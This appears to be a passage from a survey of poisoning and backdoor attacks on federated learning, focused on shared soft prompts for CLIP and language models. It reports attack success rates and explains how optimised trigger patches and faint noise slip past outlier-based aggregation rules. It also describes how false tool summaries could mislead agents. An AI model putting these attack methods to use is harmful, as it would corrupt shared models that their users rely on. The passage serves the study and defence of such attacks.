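| Server's rule | Digits, *A Little Is Enough* | Digits, XFED | CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* | CIFAR-10, XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.0 | 81.4 | 38.9 | 76.5 |
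| Median | 8.0 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.9 | 15.2 | 38.6 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 7.7 | 12.5 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| FLAME | 11.3 | 79.2 | 62.2 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

Multi-Krum averages several of the messages that Krum ranks highest. FLAME discards messages that look like outliers. FLTrust computes its own update from a small trusted dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates are similar to it.

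On the digits, FLAME was barely better than having no defence, and two other filters did no better. Mouri and colleagues explain that these defences look for outliers, and XFED's messages are designed not to stand out. A message that passes the filter also keeps its full influence. The median and trimmed mean limit how far each message can shift each number, which helped much more on the digits than on CIFAR-10.

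The table does not rule out a benefit from collusion, because its colluding attackers saw only the messages of other malicious clients, whereas those in the tests by Ergisi and colleagues saw every honest message. More uneven data did not clearly help XFED. On the digits, its damage stayed roughly the same, probably because it scales its changes to the movement of the shared model and not to the spread among honest clients.

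### Looking for patterns in language-model updates

Two defences from 2026 look for malicious clients by inspecting their updates to a language model, and neither needs clean data or an estimate of the number of attackers. In *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), 200 clients train GPT-style, BERT-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch. The server inspects only the normalisation layers, whose few weights rescale the signals inside a model. It compares each client's changes to these weights with the median of the latest changes from all the clients it has seen. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the current clients form one group or two. If there are two, the server discards the group further from the median and averages the full updates of the rest.

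With 40% of clients malicious, FedLNS achieved lower perplexity than the best of six other defences for all three model types, whether the clients' data were alike or different. Lower perplexity means that a model gives higher probability to the correct words. The largest reduction was 18.6%. But these attackers only trained on false target words and otherwise followed the protocol. Li and colleagues exclude attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers, so their result doesn't show that FedLNS protects against colluders who write their own messages. FedLNS also needs an honest majority and clients that keep the same identity from round to round.

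*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can write their own updates but must keep them close to the current shared adapter. The clients tune LoRA adapters, which add small trainable matrices to a frozen model. The defence, HMP-GAE, groups each client with the clients whose updates are most similar to its own, so the groups overlap. The server trains a small neural network to reconstruct these groups. It then gives less weight to clients whose group membership the network reconstructs poorly, or whose relation to the others has changed since the previous round. To compare rounds, the server has to store past updates.

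HMP-GAE was more accurate than Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FoolsGold, a defence that penalises clients with very similar histories. HMP-GAE averaged 91.4% accuracy over 50 rounds when Llama-3.2, with 1.2 billion weights, sorted news stories into four topics, while the best alternative averaged 90.2%. With the smaller Qwen-2.5, they averaged 89.0% and 88.0%. On a harder task with ten topics, HMP-GAE led by 1.0 percentage points with Llama-3.2 and 0.7 with Qwen-2.5.

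The news test had five honest and two malicious clients, and HMP-GAE reduced the malicious pair's weight to almost zero while keeping all five honest clients. FoolsGold nearly excluded one honest client for most of the training, yet it came second in accuracy with Qwen-2.5. Losing that client apparently did little harm to accuracy, so its data may have been much like the others'. The paper does not specify how the data was divided. It also includes no run without attackers and none with plain averaging, so readers cannot tell how much damage HMP-GAE prevented.

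### Testing updates against a loss

A server can also judge updates by their effect on a loss instead of their pattern. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the clients' weights as something to learn along with the model:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i f_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1,\quad 0\le w_i\le t$$

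Here $\theta$ is the shared model, $f_i$ is the loss of client $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. At most $s$ weights may be above zero, so the server must set $s$ low enough to exclude all the malicious clients. In each round, the server makes a trial update from the clients' gradients and requests every client's loss and gradient at the updated model. It then raises the weights of clients whose first gradients agree with the new ones and lowers the weights of clients that report high losses.

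In tests with 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, this method reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attackers used false labels and the data were moderately uneven. The next-best defence reached 62.2%. When attackers reversed their gradients and the data were more uneven, this method reached 59.4% and the next-best defence 56.2%. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, it only matched the strongest older defences.

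One weakness is that clients report their own losses, so a malicious client can gain weight by reporting a loss of zero. An honest client with difficult data may also lose weight. Parsa and colleagues prove a separate error bound for false losses, and the cap $t$ limits how much weight a lying client can gain. If two of ten clients are attackers and $t=0.25$, the attackers together can hold at most half the weight. With $s=8$ and $t=1/8$, the server can only choose which two clients to exclude, and the other eight count equally.

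A server with its own labelled data does not have to rely on the clients' reports. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, gave the server 900 images from a different collection, which lacked one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In each round, the server picked 20 of 1,000 clients and discarded the half whose updates looked least helpful on its own images. It took the geometric median of the rest, limited its size and then trained the result briefly on the 900 images. Half of the attackers reversed their updates and half trained on false labels, without colluding. These are the accuracies in per cent with fairly uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3):

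| Server's method | No attackers | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 73.8 | 66.1 | 9.0 |
| With filter | 71.7 | 56.6 | 9.9 |
| With server training | 74.1 | 66.3 | 9.3 |
| With both | 71.6 | 70.3 | 53.6 |

A model trained only on the server's images reached about 22% accuracy, so the shared model learned mostly from the clients. The last figure in the table is the most striking, because no aggregation rule that uses only the clients' messages can guarantee anything when most clients are malicious. The server's trusted images give it independent evidence about which clients to trust. The filter lowers accuracy by about two points when there are no attackers, because it still discards half the updates in every round.

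### How many clients are likely to be malicious?

Most of these experiments make between 20% and 60% of clients malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such shares are unrealistic in very large deployments, and they tested 0.1% and 0.01% instead. They concluded that plain averaging is good enough in practice, which Mouri and colleagues reject. With XFED, malicious devices don't need to communicate, but an attacker still has to infect them. In a simulated deployment of 10,000 clients, XFED reduced the performance of a filter called SignGuard by 22 points with 5% malicious clients and by 73 points with 20%. Even 5% is 500 times the 0.01% share, so these results do not resolve the objection that the simulated shares are unrealistically high.

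In a consortium, where the objection is weaker, one dishonest member is 10% of a group of ten and 5% of a group of 20. Suppose each organisation independently has a 2% chance of being malicious:

| Members | Chance of at least one malicious member | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |

With the same risk per device, a network of a million phones would almost always have very close to 2% malicious clients. A consortium would usually have none, but if it had any, their share would be one that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider implausible for phones. Collusion requires at least two members, which is 20% of a ten-member consortium and 10% of a twenty-member one.

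Clients may not become malicious independently. If every member installs the same client software, one corrupted update could turn most of them malicious at once. Mouri and colleagues consider collusion among organisations unrealistic because an attacker would have to break into several well-defended networks. That argument applies to outsiders, but not to two member firms that want to spoil a competitor's model, because they would not need to break in.

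None of these papers measures how often organisations cheat. For a consortium, two malicious clients out of 20 or two out of seven seems a reasonable bad case to prepare for. The tests with 80 malicious clients out of 200 are better understood as stress tests.

### From whole models to prompts

Attacks that stay within the honest spread should also work on soft prompts and word probabilities, because they can be applied to any list of numbers. They remain possible when messages are shorter. If attackers shift every number by one standard deviation from the honest average, their message is as far from that average as a typical honest message, whether it contains the 20,480 numbers of a soft prompt for T5 or the 1.3 million weights of the image classifier that Ergisi and colleagues trained. The effect depends on the ratio of the honest spread to the average honest change, and these experiments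 measure that ratio only indirectly and never for prompts.

Checking that word probabilities are valid would not stop such attacks, because values between two honest reports are always valid. AsynDBT's sign penalty settles at the median when reports are fixed, so it would share the median's weakness when honest clients differ widely.

The amount of damage is harder to predict. An attack on a whole network can destroy everything the network has learned, while a bad prompt leaves the frozen model intact. Clients can drop the prompt, but those without labelled examples might not detect the damage.

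Some of the defences would transfer to prompt tuning more easily than others. FedLNS inspects normalisation layers, which do not change in a frozen model, so it would have nothing to work with. PRODIGY should transfer easily because it needs only lists of numbers. HMP-GAE could probably be adapted. Its tests on adapters are the closest to prompt tuning, but an adapter usually has many more numbers than a prompt. Learnable weights require a second set of losses and gradients in every round, which would mean many more queries for clients that estimate gradients by querying a black-box model.

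Trusted data may be the most practical option. Testing 20 clients' prompts on 100 labelled sentences would take 2,000 queries per round. However, trusted data could make the clients less necessary. The 900 images that Mai and colleagues used were far too few to train an image classifier, but AsynDBT tuned prompts with only ten examples per class, so a server with 900 labelled sentences might find a good prompt by itself.

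The clients would then be most useful where their data contain something the server's data lack, but a filter based on the server's data may discard those clients. Mouri and colleagues found a related problem when they tested FLTrust on shopping records. When 90% of the trusted examples came from one class instead of 10%, accuracy without attackers fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and the damage from XFED rose from 8.8 to 17.1 points.

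## Backdoor experiments on shared prompts

The earliest test of a backdoor in a shared prompt, on text models in 2022, found almost no effect. Later experiments on CLIP reached attack success rates above 90% on several datasets, in one study with a single malicious client among 20. Better triggers probably account for most of the change. A trigger trained against the frozen model can also change many of its answers without any malicious message reaching the server, so aggregation rules can solve only part of the problem.

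### Ordinary poisoning achieved little

In *FedPrompt*, Zhao, Du and colleagues had ten clients tune soft prompts of 20 vectors, which the server averaged in each of 20 rounds. They used BERT, RoBERTa and T5, language models with up to 223 million weights, on eight tasks, such as rating film reviews and recognising spam. The one malicious client added a trigger word to its training texts and gave them the target label, but otherwise followed the protocol.

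After a single round of local tuning with BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, the malicious client's prompt had an attack success rate of 100%. The shared prompt's rate was only 13.3%, compared with 12.4% in a run without an attacker. Most of that 13.3% is ordinary error, because a prompt that misjudges one review in ten will sometimes give the target answer anyway. Across all 48 combinations of model, task and data split, the poisoning changed the shared prompt's rate by between −5.3 and +5.8 percentage points. It may have had a small real effect on one spam dataset, Lingspam, where the rate rose from almost zero to about 4–6% in all six combinations.

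Zhao and colleagues think averaging cancelled the backdoor, and warn that attacks designed for federated learning might do better. Their test also provides little evidence about differing data, because clients in the uneven split held different amounts of data rather than different classes.

Later results suggest that the weak trigger mattered more than the use of text. In *ShadowFPT*, Zhai, Li and colleagues compared several attacks on CLIP with one malicious client among 20. These are the attack success rates in per cent under plain averaging, when clients tuned only the text side of the prompt:

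| Attack | Trigger | Caltech101 | Flowers | UCF101 (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 2.1 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| A3FL | Optimised during federated training | 64.6 | 97.9 | 49.9 |
| ShadowFPT | Trained on the frozen model first, then adjusted each round | 92.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

BadNets works much like the attack in *FedPrompt*, except that its trigger is a patch instead of a word, and it was about as ineffective. The attacks that optimized their triggers for the model were far more effective, though they also used only one malicious client.

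### Faint noise and five defences

In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar made a quarter of the clients malicious. Each malicious client learned its own noise pattern, too faint for a person to notice. It added the pattern to some of its training images and relabelled them with the target class. It then tuned its prompt on the altered and unaltered images together and sent the server the result, which looked like an ordinary prompt.

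One of the defences in the comparison, *norm bounding*, shrinks any update that is longer than a limit, here the median length of all the clients' updates. FLAME, besides discarding outliers, limits the size of the remaining updates and adds noise to the result. The last row of the table is a filter that Khan and colleagues designed themselves. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Server's rule | Aircraft | Flowers | Textures | Food101 | Pets |
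|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.9 | 41.7 | 34.8 | 20.6 | 16.3 |
| Norm bounding | 86.2 | 22.0 | 37.5 | 17.2 | 22.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.1 | 12.3 | 31.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Median | 79.4 | 10.4 | 28.1 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| FLAME | 16.4 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| SABRE-FL's filter | 7.6 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Under plain averaging, the attack lowered clean accuracy by three points on Flowers and by less than one point on the other datasets.

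The attack's success depended as much on the dataset as on the defence. Even without an attack, the shared prompt classified only 32.3% of the aircraft correctly, since many of the 100 variants look alike. An image that CLIP can barely classify probably needs only a small change to be assigned to the attacker's class. Norm bounding had little effect on most datasets, and on textures and pets it left a higher attack success rate than plain averaging. This suggests that the malicious updates did not have unusually large norms.

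Attack success rose as Khan and colleagues increased the number of training examples per class from 2 to 16, reaching more than 85% on Aircraft and Food101. They attribute this to prompts memorising the poisoned examples better when tuned on more examples.

### A filter that trusts what clients submit

The filter in *SABRE-FL* detects the noise through image embeddings, the lists of 512 numbers that CLIP's image encoder produces. The noise has to change an image's embedding because the attack works by moving it towards the target class. Before training, the server adds noise triggers to images from a public dataset, Caltech101, and trains a small network to tell their embeddings from clean ones. In each round, every client submits its prompt and the embeddings of its images. The server calculates the share of each client's embeddings that the network flags as suspicious, drops the $m$ clients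 with the highest shares, and averages the prompts of the others.

The network correctly classified more than 90% of embeddings from datasets it had not seen in training. If it is right 90% of the time for images with and without the trigger, and a malicious client has added the trigger to half of its 100 images, the network flags about 50 of that client's images, compared with about 10 out of 100 for an honest client. Averaging over many images makes the ranking far more reliable than a decision about any one image.

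The server has to choose $m$ in advance. Attack success on textures was 11.3% when Khan and colleagues deliberately left one malicious client in the average, and 25.5% when they left in four. Dropping one or two honest clients by mistake barely changed clean accuracy, but that result depends on how the data are divided. If clients hold disjoint classes, dropping an honest client removes every training example of its classes.

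The filter also became unreliable when the clients' data differed strongly. These are the attack success rates in per cent for two datasets, with a smaller Dirichlet parameter $\beta$ meaning more uneven data:

| $\beta$ | Aircraft, plain average | Aircraft, filter | Food101, plain average | Food101, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.7 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 85.0 | 33.0 | 14.7 | 2.4 |
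| 0.5 | 85.7 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| 0.3 | 86.7 | 83.9 | 71.6 | 19.9 |
| 0.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 56.7 | 37.3 |

The figures vary too much to support a smooth trend, but on Aircraft the filter clearly failed at the two settings with the most uneven data. At $\beta=0.1$ the attack did better with the filter than without it, probably because the network flagged honest clients whose few classes looked unusual. If two of eight clients are malicious and the server drops two honest ones, the attackers' share of the average rises from 25% to 33%.

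A more basic weakness is that the filter needs truthful embeddings. Most work on robust aggregation assumes that a malicious client can send anything, including a poisoned prompt with the embeddings of untouched images. The server cannot check that a prompt came from the images whose embeddings it received. If the malicious clients look clean, the server still drops $m$ clients, and most or all of them will be honest. The experiments cover only clients that corrupt their data and send its true embeddings. Khan and colleagues leave attackers who alter the prompt itself to future work.

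### Inspection and privacy

Clients use federated tuning because they do not want to reveal their data, but most defences work by inspecting what each client sends. *Secure aggregation*, a family of cryptographic methods, lets a server compute the sum of the clients' messages without revealing any individual message. The sum is enough for a plain average, but Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and FLAME compare individual messages, so combining them with secure aggregation requires much more elaborate cryptography. A consortium may therefore have to choose between hiding each member's prompt from the server and checking it.

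SABRE-FL's filter requires clients to upload embeddings of their images as well as their prompts. A client with 800 images would upload about 410,000 numbers for inspection, 200 times as many as in its four-vector prompt. Khan and colleagues argue that the risk of someone reconstructing the images is small because the frozen encoder never learns from client data and its embeddings are not meant for reconstruction, though they acknowledge that such attacks are improving.

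This argument understates the problem, because the server can learn what an image shows without reconstructing it. CLIP is designed to compare image embeddings with phrases, so an operator who received a hospital's embeddings could rank them by similarity to "a photo of a skin tumour" using only the public model.

Clients can instead add privacy noise to their messages. On SST-2, this lowered the accuracy of the shared prompts in *FedPrompt* by 4.4 to 6.6 points. Tests with a stronger attack do not support the idea that the noise also suppresses a backdoor.

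### Malicious clients with a common trigger

*BadPromptFL*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, describes that stronger attack. The malicious clients privately combine their noise patterns after each round, so they all train their prompts on the same trigger. The server receives only the prompts. Training ran for 100 rounds on eight image datasets with two versions of CLIP, and clients had either the same classes or disjoint ones.

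With the larger version, which encodes images with a vision transformer (ViT), attack success was 97.5% on the satellite images of EuroSAT and 90.4% on UCF101 when clients held the same classes, and 99.5% and 95.4% when they held disjoint classes. The attack changed clean accuracy by less than two points in all four cases. The EuroSAT and UCF101 results are the safest to use because the paper's tables contain what looks like a copying error for some other datasets with disjoint classes. The tuned prompt and the untuned model have exactly the same accuracy there.

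On Pets, attack success was 63.3% with the same classes, much higher than the 16.3% that Khan and colleagues measured. Sharing one trigger probably helped, since every malicious prompt then pushes the average in the same direction. But the two studies also differ in noise strength and training length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of collusion.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 40%. In most cases, attack success approached 100% once the share passed 20%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The backdoor usually became effective within the first 10 to 20 rounds, so stopping early would not have avoided it. The attack also worked when data was uneven, with success still above 70% on all four datasets tested at $\beta=0.1$.

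The defence results are less uniform than the attack results. This table gives clean accuracy and attack success for the ViT version with disjoint classes, in per cent:

| Server's method | EuroSAT, accuracy | EuroSAT, attack success | UCF101, accuracy | UCF101, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 47.5 | – | 66.8 | – |
| Plain average | 75.2 | 99.5 | 77.6 | 95.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 77.4 | 93.3 | 78.1 | 97.1 |
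| Privacy noise | 39.7 | 89.4 | 66.1 | 78.3 |
| FoolsGold | 42.1 | 35.1 | 52.5 | 6.7 |
| Multi Metric | 76.8 | 6.2 | 77.3 | 42.6 |

FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients that resemble one another, cut attack success but left clean accuracy below that of the untuned model. Adding noise also left clean accuracy below that level, and it barely weakened the backdoor.

Multi Metric, which compares updates by both size and direction, looks like the best choice in the table, but with the smaller version of CLIP it left attack success at 99.9% on EuroSAT and 99.1% on UCF101. A server operator could not have predicted this from the ViT results.

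### One malicious client in twenty

*ShadowFPT* can work with a single malicious client, and the experiment had one among 20. Each client held five classes that no other client had. The trigger was a 32 × 32 pixel patch in the corner of the image. Before federated training began, the attacker trained the patch so that CLIP's frozen encoder represented any image carrying it much like an image of the target class. In each round, the malicious client adjusted the patch to the current shared prompt, tuned its own prompt on clean and triggered images, and sent only the prompt.

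Zhai and colleagues tried nine aggregation rules, including FLTrust, which relies on trusted data at the server. CRFL limits the size of the shared result and adds noise, in order to prove that small triggers cannot change an answer. LaSA keeps only the largest changes in each message before filtering. The table shows attack success in per cent, averaged over three datasets and three kinds of prompt (on the text side of CLIP, on the image side, or both):

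| Server's rule | Strongest earlier attack | ShadowFPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 60.9 | 98.3 |
| Bucketing | 60.1 | 98.2 |
| FoolsGold | 40.0 | 96.9 |
| FLTrust | 33.3 | 98.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 32.6 | 98.0 |
| Krum | 22.7 | 96.6 |
| CRFL | 22.3 | 96.9 |
| LaSA | 21.3 | 97.9 |
| FLAME | 13.2 | 97.9 |

Most of the rules gave real protection against the earlier attacks, but even the best of them lowered ShadowFPT's success rate by less than two points compared with plain averaging. Clean accuracy under ShadowFPT was on average 1.7 points lower than under the strongest earlier attacks, and the gap reached 5.8 points on Flowers when clients tuned only the text side. ShadowFPT's success rate averaged 95.6% when the attacker trained the patch only on its own client's images, compared with 97.7% when it used public images.

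The way Zhai and colleagues divided the data probably helped the attacker. They assume that the malicious client has images of the target class, and no two clients share a class, so no honest client has images of that class to counteract the malicious client's.

### Why rules that look for outliers miss it

CLIP uses the prompt and each class name to produce an embedding for that class, then picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.20 with the attacker's target, "cat". To change the prediction alone, a poisoned prompt would need to raise the score for "cat" by more than 0.10. Because the prompt affects the classification of every image, this would also make CLIP label many ordinary photographs of dogs as cats. Both the large update and the drop in accuracy could expose the attacker.

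With a trained trigger, most of the increase in similarity comes from changing the image, which the server never receives. If the patch raises the similarity with "cat" to 0.29, the prompt has to add only a little over 0.01 to change the class. If the prompt adds 0.02, the photograph with the patch scores 0.31 for "cat" and is classified as a cat, while the same photograph without the patch scores 0.22 and is still classified as a dog.

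Averaging does not necessarily cancel such a small change. If a client has a twentieth of the weight and its update moves the score by 0.02, the score under the shared prompt shifts by 0.001. Over 20 such rounds, the total can reach 0.02, provided that honest clients' updates do not reverse the shift. They are unlikely to, because none of those clients' images contain the patch and their accuracy has hardly changed.

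Each rule then lacks the signal it was designed to detect. The trimmed mean removes only extreme values. FoolsGold searches for groups of similar clients, but there is only one attacker. The malicious client also tunes on ordinary images, so its update can agree with the one that FLTrust computes from trusted data. Krum may even favour the malicious prompt. With disjoint classes, the honest prompts lie far apart, so a malicious prompt near the middle is closer to its neighbours than most honest prompts are. If Krum selects it, it becomes the shared prompt for that round.

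Zhai and colleagues support this explanation with a plot in which the malicious prompt lies almost at the centre of the honest ones, while prompts from earlier attacks lie farther away. The plot shows only the two directions in which the prompts vary most, so the malicious prompt could still differ in another direction, and a server that knew which one might detect it. *FedPrompt* had proposed a simple check that rejects prompts whose numbers have an unusual mean or standard deviation. An attack that stays this close to the honest prompts would probably pass it.

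The nine rules did not include SABRE-FL's filter. It might detect the patch, because the patch moves image embeddings far. But Khan and colleagues trained their network on faint noise rather than patches, and the filter failed on some datasets when clients' data differed strongly. The malicious client could also withhold the embeddings of its triggered images.

### What the trigger does by itself

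A trigger patch can cause misclassifications even when no client has poisoned the shared prompt, so a high attack success rate does not show that the prompt is the cause. On Caltech101, Zhai and colleagues also tested the pretrained patch on unpoisoned text-side shared prompts. On average over the nine rules, CLIP still assigned 49.8% of the triggered images to the target class.

No aggregation rule can remove this part of the attack, because the server receives only honest messages. The rate was 25.2% under Krum and 32.0% under FLTrust, since each rule produces a different prompt from the same clients. A server could therefore happen to choose a rule with a lower rate, but an outsider with a copy of CLIP could carry out this attack without joining the federation.

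The full attack raised the average to 90.4%. A perfect defence against malicious messages could have prevented at most the additional 40.6 points on average. Aggregation may be able to prevent even less, because in the full attack the client also readjusts the patch to every new shared prompt, and it only has to receive the prompt to do this. The experiment does not separate the effect of that adjustment from the effect of the poisoned messages.

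The faint noise in the other two studies seems to rely much more on the shared prompt. With SABRE-FL's filter in place, attack success on Flowers fell from 41.7% to 1.1%, so the noise had almost no effect with a prompt made mostly by honest clients. In the BadPromptFL tests on EuroSAT, Multi Metric reduced success from 99.5% to 6.2% without lowering clean accuracy. Good filtering can defeat this kind of attack, but it helps less against a stronger trigger, which relies less on the shared prompt.

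Backdoors can also enter through the material that all the clients start from. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, studied servers that use GPT-4 or the image generator Dall-E to produce extra training data. Their attacker tampers with the instructions to the generator to put a trigger in some of the synthetic examples. The server uses those examples to prepare the clients' models and later to combine the models. Although all the clients trained on clean data and sent honest updates, attack success reached 96.4% with 100 clients holding similar CIFAR-10 data. It was 4.0% when malicious clients tried to plant the backdoor themselves. These experiments used whole models, but a server that prepared a shared prompt on synthetic examples would face the same risk.

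A backdoor can also come from the frozen model. *BadBone* (2026) describes image models that an attacker has altered so that prompts tuned on them for particular tasks inherit a backdoor. If all clients downloaded the same altered model, they would be compromised before the first training round.

### What could help

A server can test the combined prompt before sending it out, but ordinary test images do not reveal a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an established test, searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign any image to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues ran the test with 500 images, more than a server in their setting would have. The scores were between 1.1 and 1.7, below the threshold of 2 that indicates a backdoor, possibly because CLIP's frozen encoder is easy to mislead towards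 many classes, so the attacker's class does not stand out.

Comparing prompts over time might reveal more. The server could train its own triggers against the original prompt and again against each new shared prompt. If it suddenly became much easier for triggers to push inputs into one class, the server could return to an earlier prompt. No published work seems to have tested this on shared prompts, and an attacker who changed the prompt gradually might avoid a sudden jump.

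Removing a backdoor after training is also difficult. The pruning method CLP removes parts of a model that react too strongly to small changes. Zhang and colleagues found that light pruning left both clean accuracy and attack success high, while heavier pruning lowered both. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) combines filtering with a later repair step, in which the server uses CLIP as a guide and a dataset it builds itself. It outperformed earlier defences for image models under widely varying data and shares of malicious clients. For prompts tuned on CLIP, the guide would be the model the triggers exploit, so it could share the weakness it is supposed to correct.

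Checking images at the time of use does not depend on honest clients. One such check, STRIP, blends each incoming image with others and tests whether the model's answer stays the same. The answer should stay the same if the image contains a strong trigger and change if the image is clean. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the results for triggered and clean images largely overlapped, so no threshold separated them well.

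The detector in SABRE-FL could serve the same purpose. Anyone using the prompt could run the detector locally on the embedding of each incoming image. Clients would not have to upload embeddings, and a false report during training would not affect the check. It could also catch triggers that work without a poisoned prompt. But it would have to classify each image individually, without the averaging that makes the ranking of clients reliable. At 90% accuracy, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every 1,000 clean images. The detector would also need training on triggers similar to those attackers are likely to use.

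A user could instead compare the shared prompt's answer with the untuned model's and examine any image on which they differ. This could reveal some cases in which the shared prompt changed the answer, but tuning is supposed to change answers. On EuroSAT with disjoint classes, plain averaging raised accuracy from 47.5% to 75.2%, so the two prompts must have disagreed on at least 27.7% of ordinary images. The check would take less work where tuning adds little, but clients also have the least to gain from a shared prompt in those cases.

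Limiting what clients share may help less than it seems. Soft prompts are already tiny compared with the models they steer, and ShadowFPT succeeded with prompts on either the image or the text side of CLIP. A smaller prompt would not reduce accuracy much. In *FedPrompt*, BERT scored 90.2% on SST-2 with 20 vectors and 87.1% with one. It is an open question whether a smaller prompt would also hinder a backdoor. If the trigger already brings the model close to the attacker's target output, a single vector might be enough.

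### Text models and real deployments

The strongest attacks all use images, which give an attacker thousands of pixel values to adjust in small steps. A text trigger consists of words or characters, which cannot be adjusted so finely, so text models may be harder to attack through a shared prompt. However, a language model can produce free text, so a backdoor could aim at more than a wrong label. *FedPrompt* tested only a simple trigger on small models that are now several generations old, so it cannot show whether text models are harder to attack. *FedGraph* (2026) still describes backdoors in the federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored, and no published test seems to combine an optimised text trigger with a shared soft prompt.

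For images, the simulations add the trigger directly to the digital file. A real attacker would need access to the images the victim classifies, or a trigger that survives being photographed, cropped and compressed. Faint noise may be especially fragile. A printed patch could be easier to use, but people could see it.

In *FedPrompt*, *BadPromptFL* and *ShadowFPT*, all clients took part in every round. If a server instead chose 100 of 10,000 phones at random each round, a single malicious phone would take part about once in 100 rounds, and honest updates might gradually remove its backdoor in between. The single attacker in *ShadowFPT* is more realistic for a group of 20 hospitals or banks that all join every round, although real members would rarely have no classes in common.

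## Evidence from systems that exchange text, examples or context vectors

In the backdoor experiments, the server averaged numerical prompts. Several newer systems have no shared prompt. Their clients send answers, written advice or context vectors, and the way the server combines these determines how widely one malicious message can affect the results. There seem to be no published tests of these systems with malicious clients. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on the examples and documents given to a single model.

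### Answers refined over several rounds

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated In-Context Learning*, designed Fed-ICL, a system for answering questions. Each client keeps its solved examples to itself and uses them to help answer a set of questions. The clients and the server pass the answers back and forth for several rounds, improving them each time, without transmitting model weights. Wang and colleagues prove that the process converges and report strong results on standard question-answering benchmarks with little communication.

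*FERA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a successor by some of the same researchers. Clients send the server their reasoning and a measure of how uncertain their model was. A model at the server compares the clients' reasoning, gives less weight to poorly supported steps and writes a combined version, which the clients use in the next round. With small open models at the clients and GPT-4o-mini at the server, FERA correctly answered 95.1% of school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 84.3% of algebra problems (AQUA-RAT) and 63.9% of questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 88.0%, 76.9% and 43.6% when it took a majority vote over as many attempts as FERA made. The first two tests had only 70 problems each, but FERA's scores were similar with 200.

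If a false answer from one client survives the merging, every client receives it as context, and honest clients may repeat it. In the next round, the server would then receive the same answer from several clients, although only one had reached it independently.

Clients also report their own uncertainty, so a malicious client could understate it to be given more weight, much as it could falsify its entropy figures in FedRAPP. FERA's comparison of the clients' reasoning might still catch a badly supported answer. When a reviewer raised the problem, Wang and colleagues replied that FERA assumes clients do not act strategically and does not aim for guarantees against those that do.

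### Summaries that every client receives whole

In *Federated In-Context LLM Agent Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a single round to teach AI agents to operate software tools. Each client has records of users' requests, the tool that handled each one and the inputs that tool needed. A language model turns these records into a summary of what each tool does, when to use it, what to avoid and how to combine it with other tools. The server joins all the summaries into one document and sends it to every client. When a request arrives, the client's agent searches the document for relevant passages and reads only those.

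With five clients, each holding records for a different set of tools, the agents used the tools correctly in 57.6% of cases. Six methods that trained and averaged adapters scored between 26.1% and 43.5%. With eight clients, the agents' score fell to 44.6%, level with the best of the other methods. The system transmitted 0.078 megabytes, while each alternative transmitted 26,000 megabytes.

The reduction in communication is clear, but the gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues gave their own agent extra training in following the required output format. They also used DeepSeek-V2, a much larger model than the agents' Llama 3 8B, to write the summaries and to judge whether the agents had used the tools correctly.

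This server passes on malicious summaries unchanged, however many honest clients there are. The search step limits when an agent reads a summary, but an attacker can write its summary about the requests it wants to affect. The design does not check that a client has any records for the tools it describes. If each honest client knows a different set of tools, no other honest client can contradict a false description. An agent that follows false advice may also call the wrong tool or give it the wrong inputs, so the damage could go beyond a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues did not test any of this.

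### Averaged context vectors

In *IFed-ICL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Implicit Federated In-context Learning For Task-Specific LLM Fine-Tuning*), clients send numbers instead of text. Each client runs its solved examples through a language model and records the outputs of the two main parts of every layer, the attention block and the feed-forward block. It averages these outputs over its examples and sends the result to the server, which averages over clients with equal weights.

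To use the average, a client adds it to the model's internal signal. If $r_l$ is that signal after layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the layer's two outputs for the current input, then

$$r_l=r_{l-1}+(\lambda_l^a\,\bar a_l+\beta_l^a\,a_l)+(\lambda_l^m\,\bar m_l+\beta_l^m\,m_l)$$

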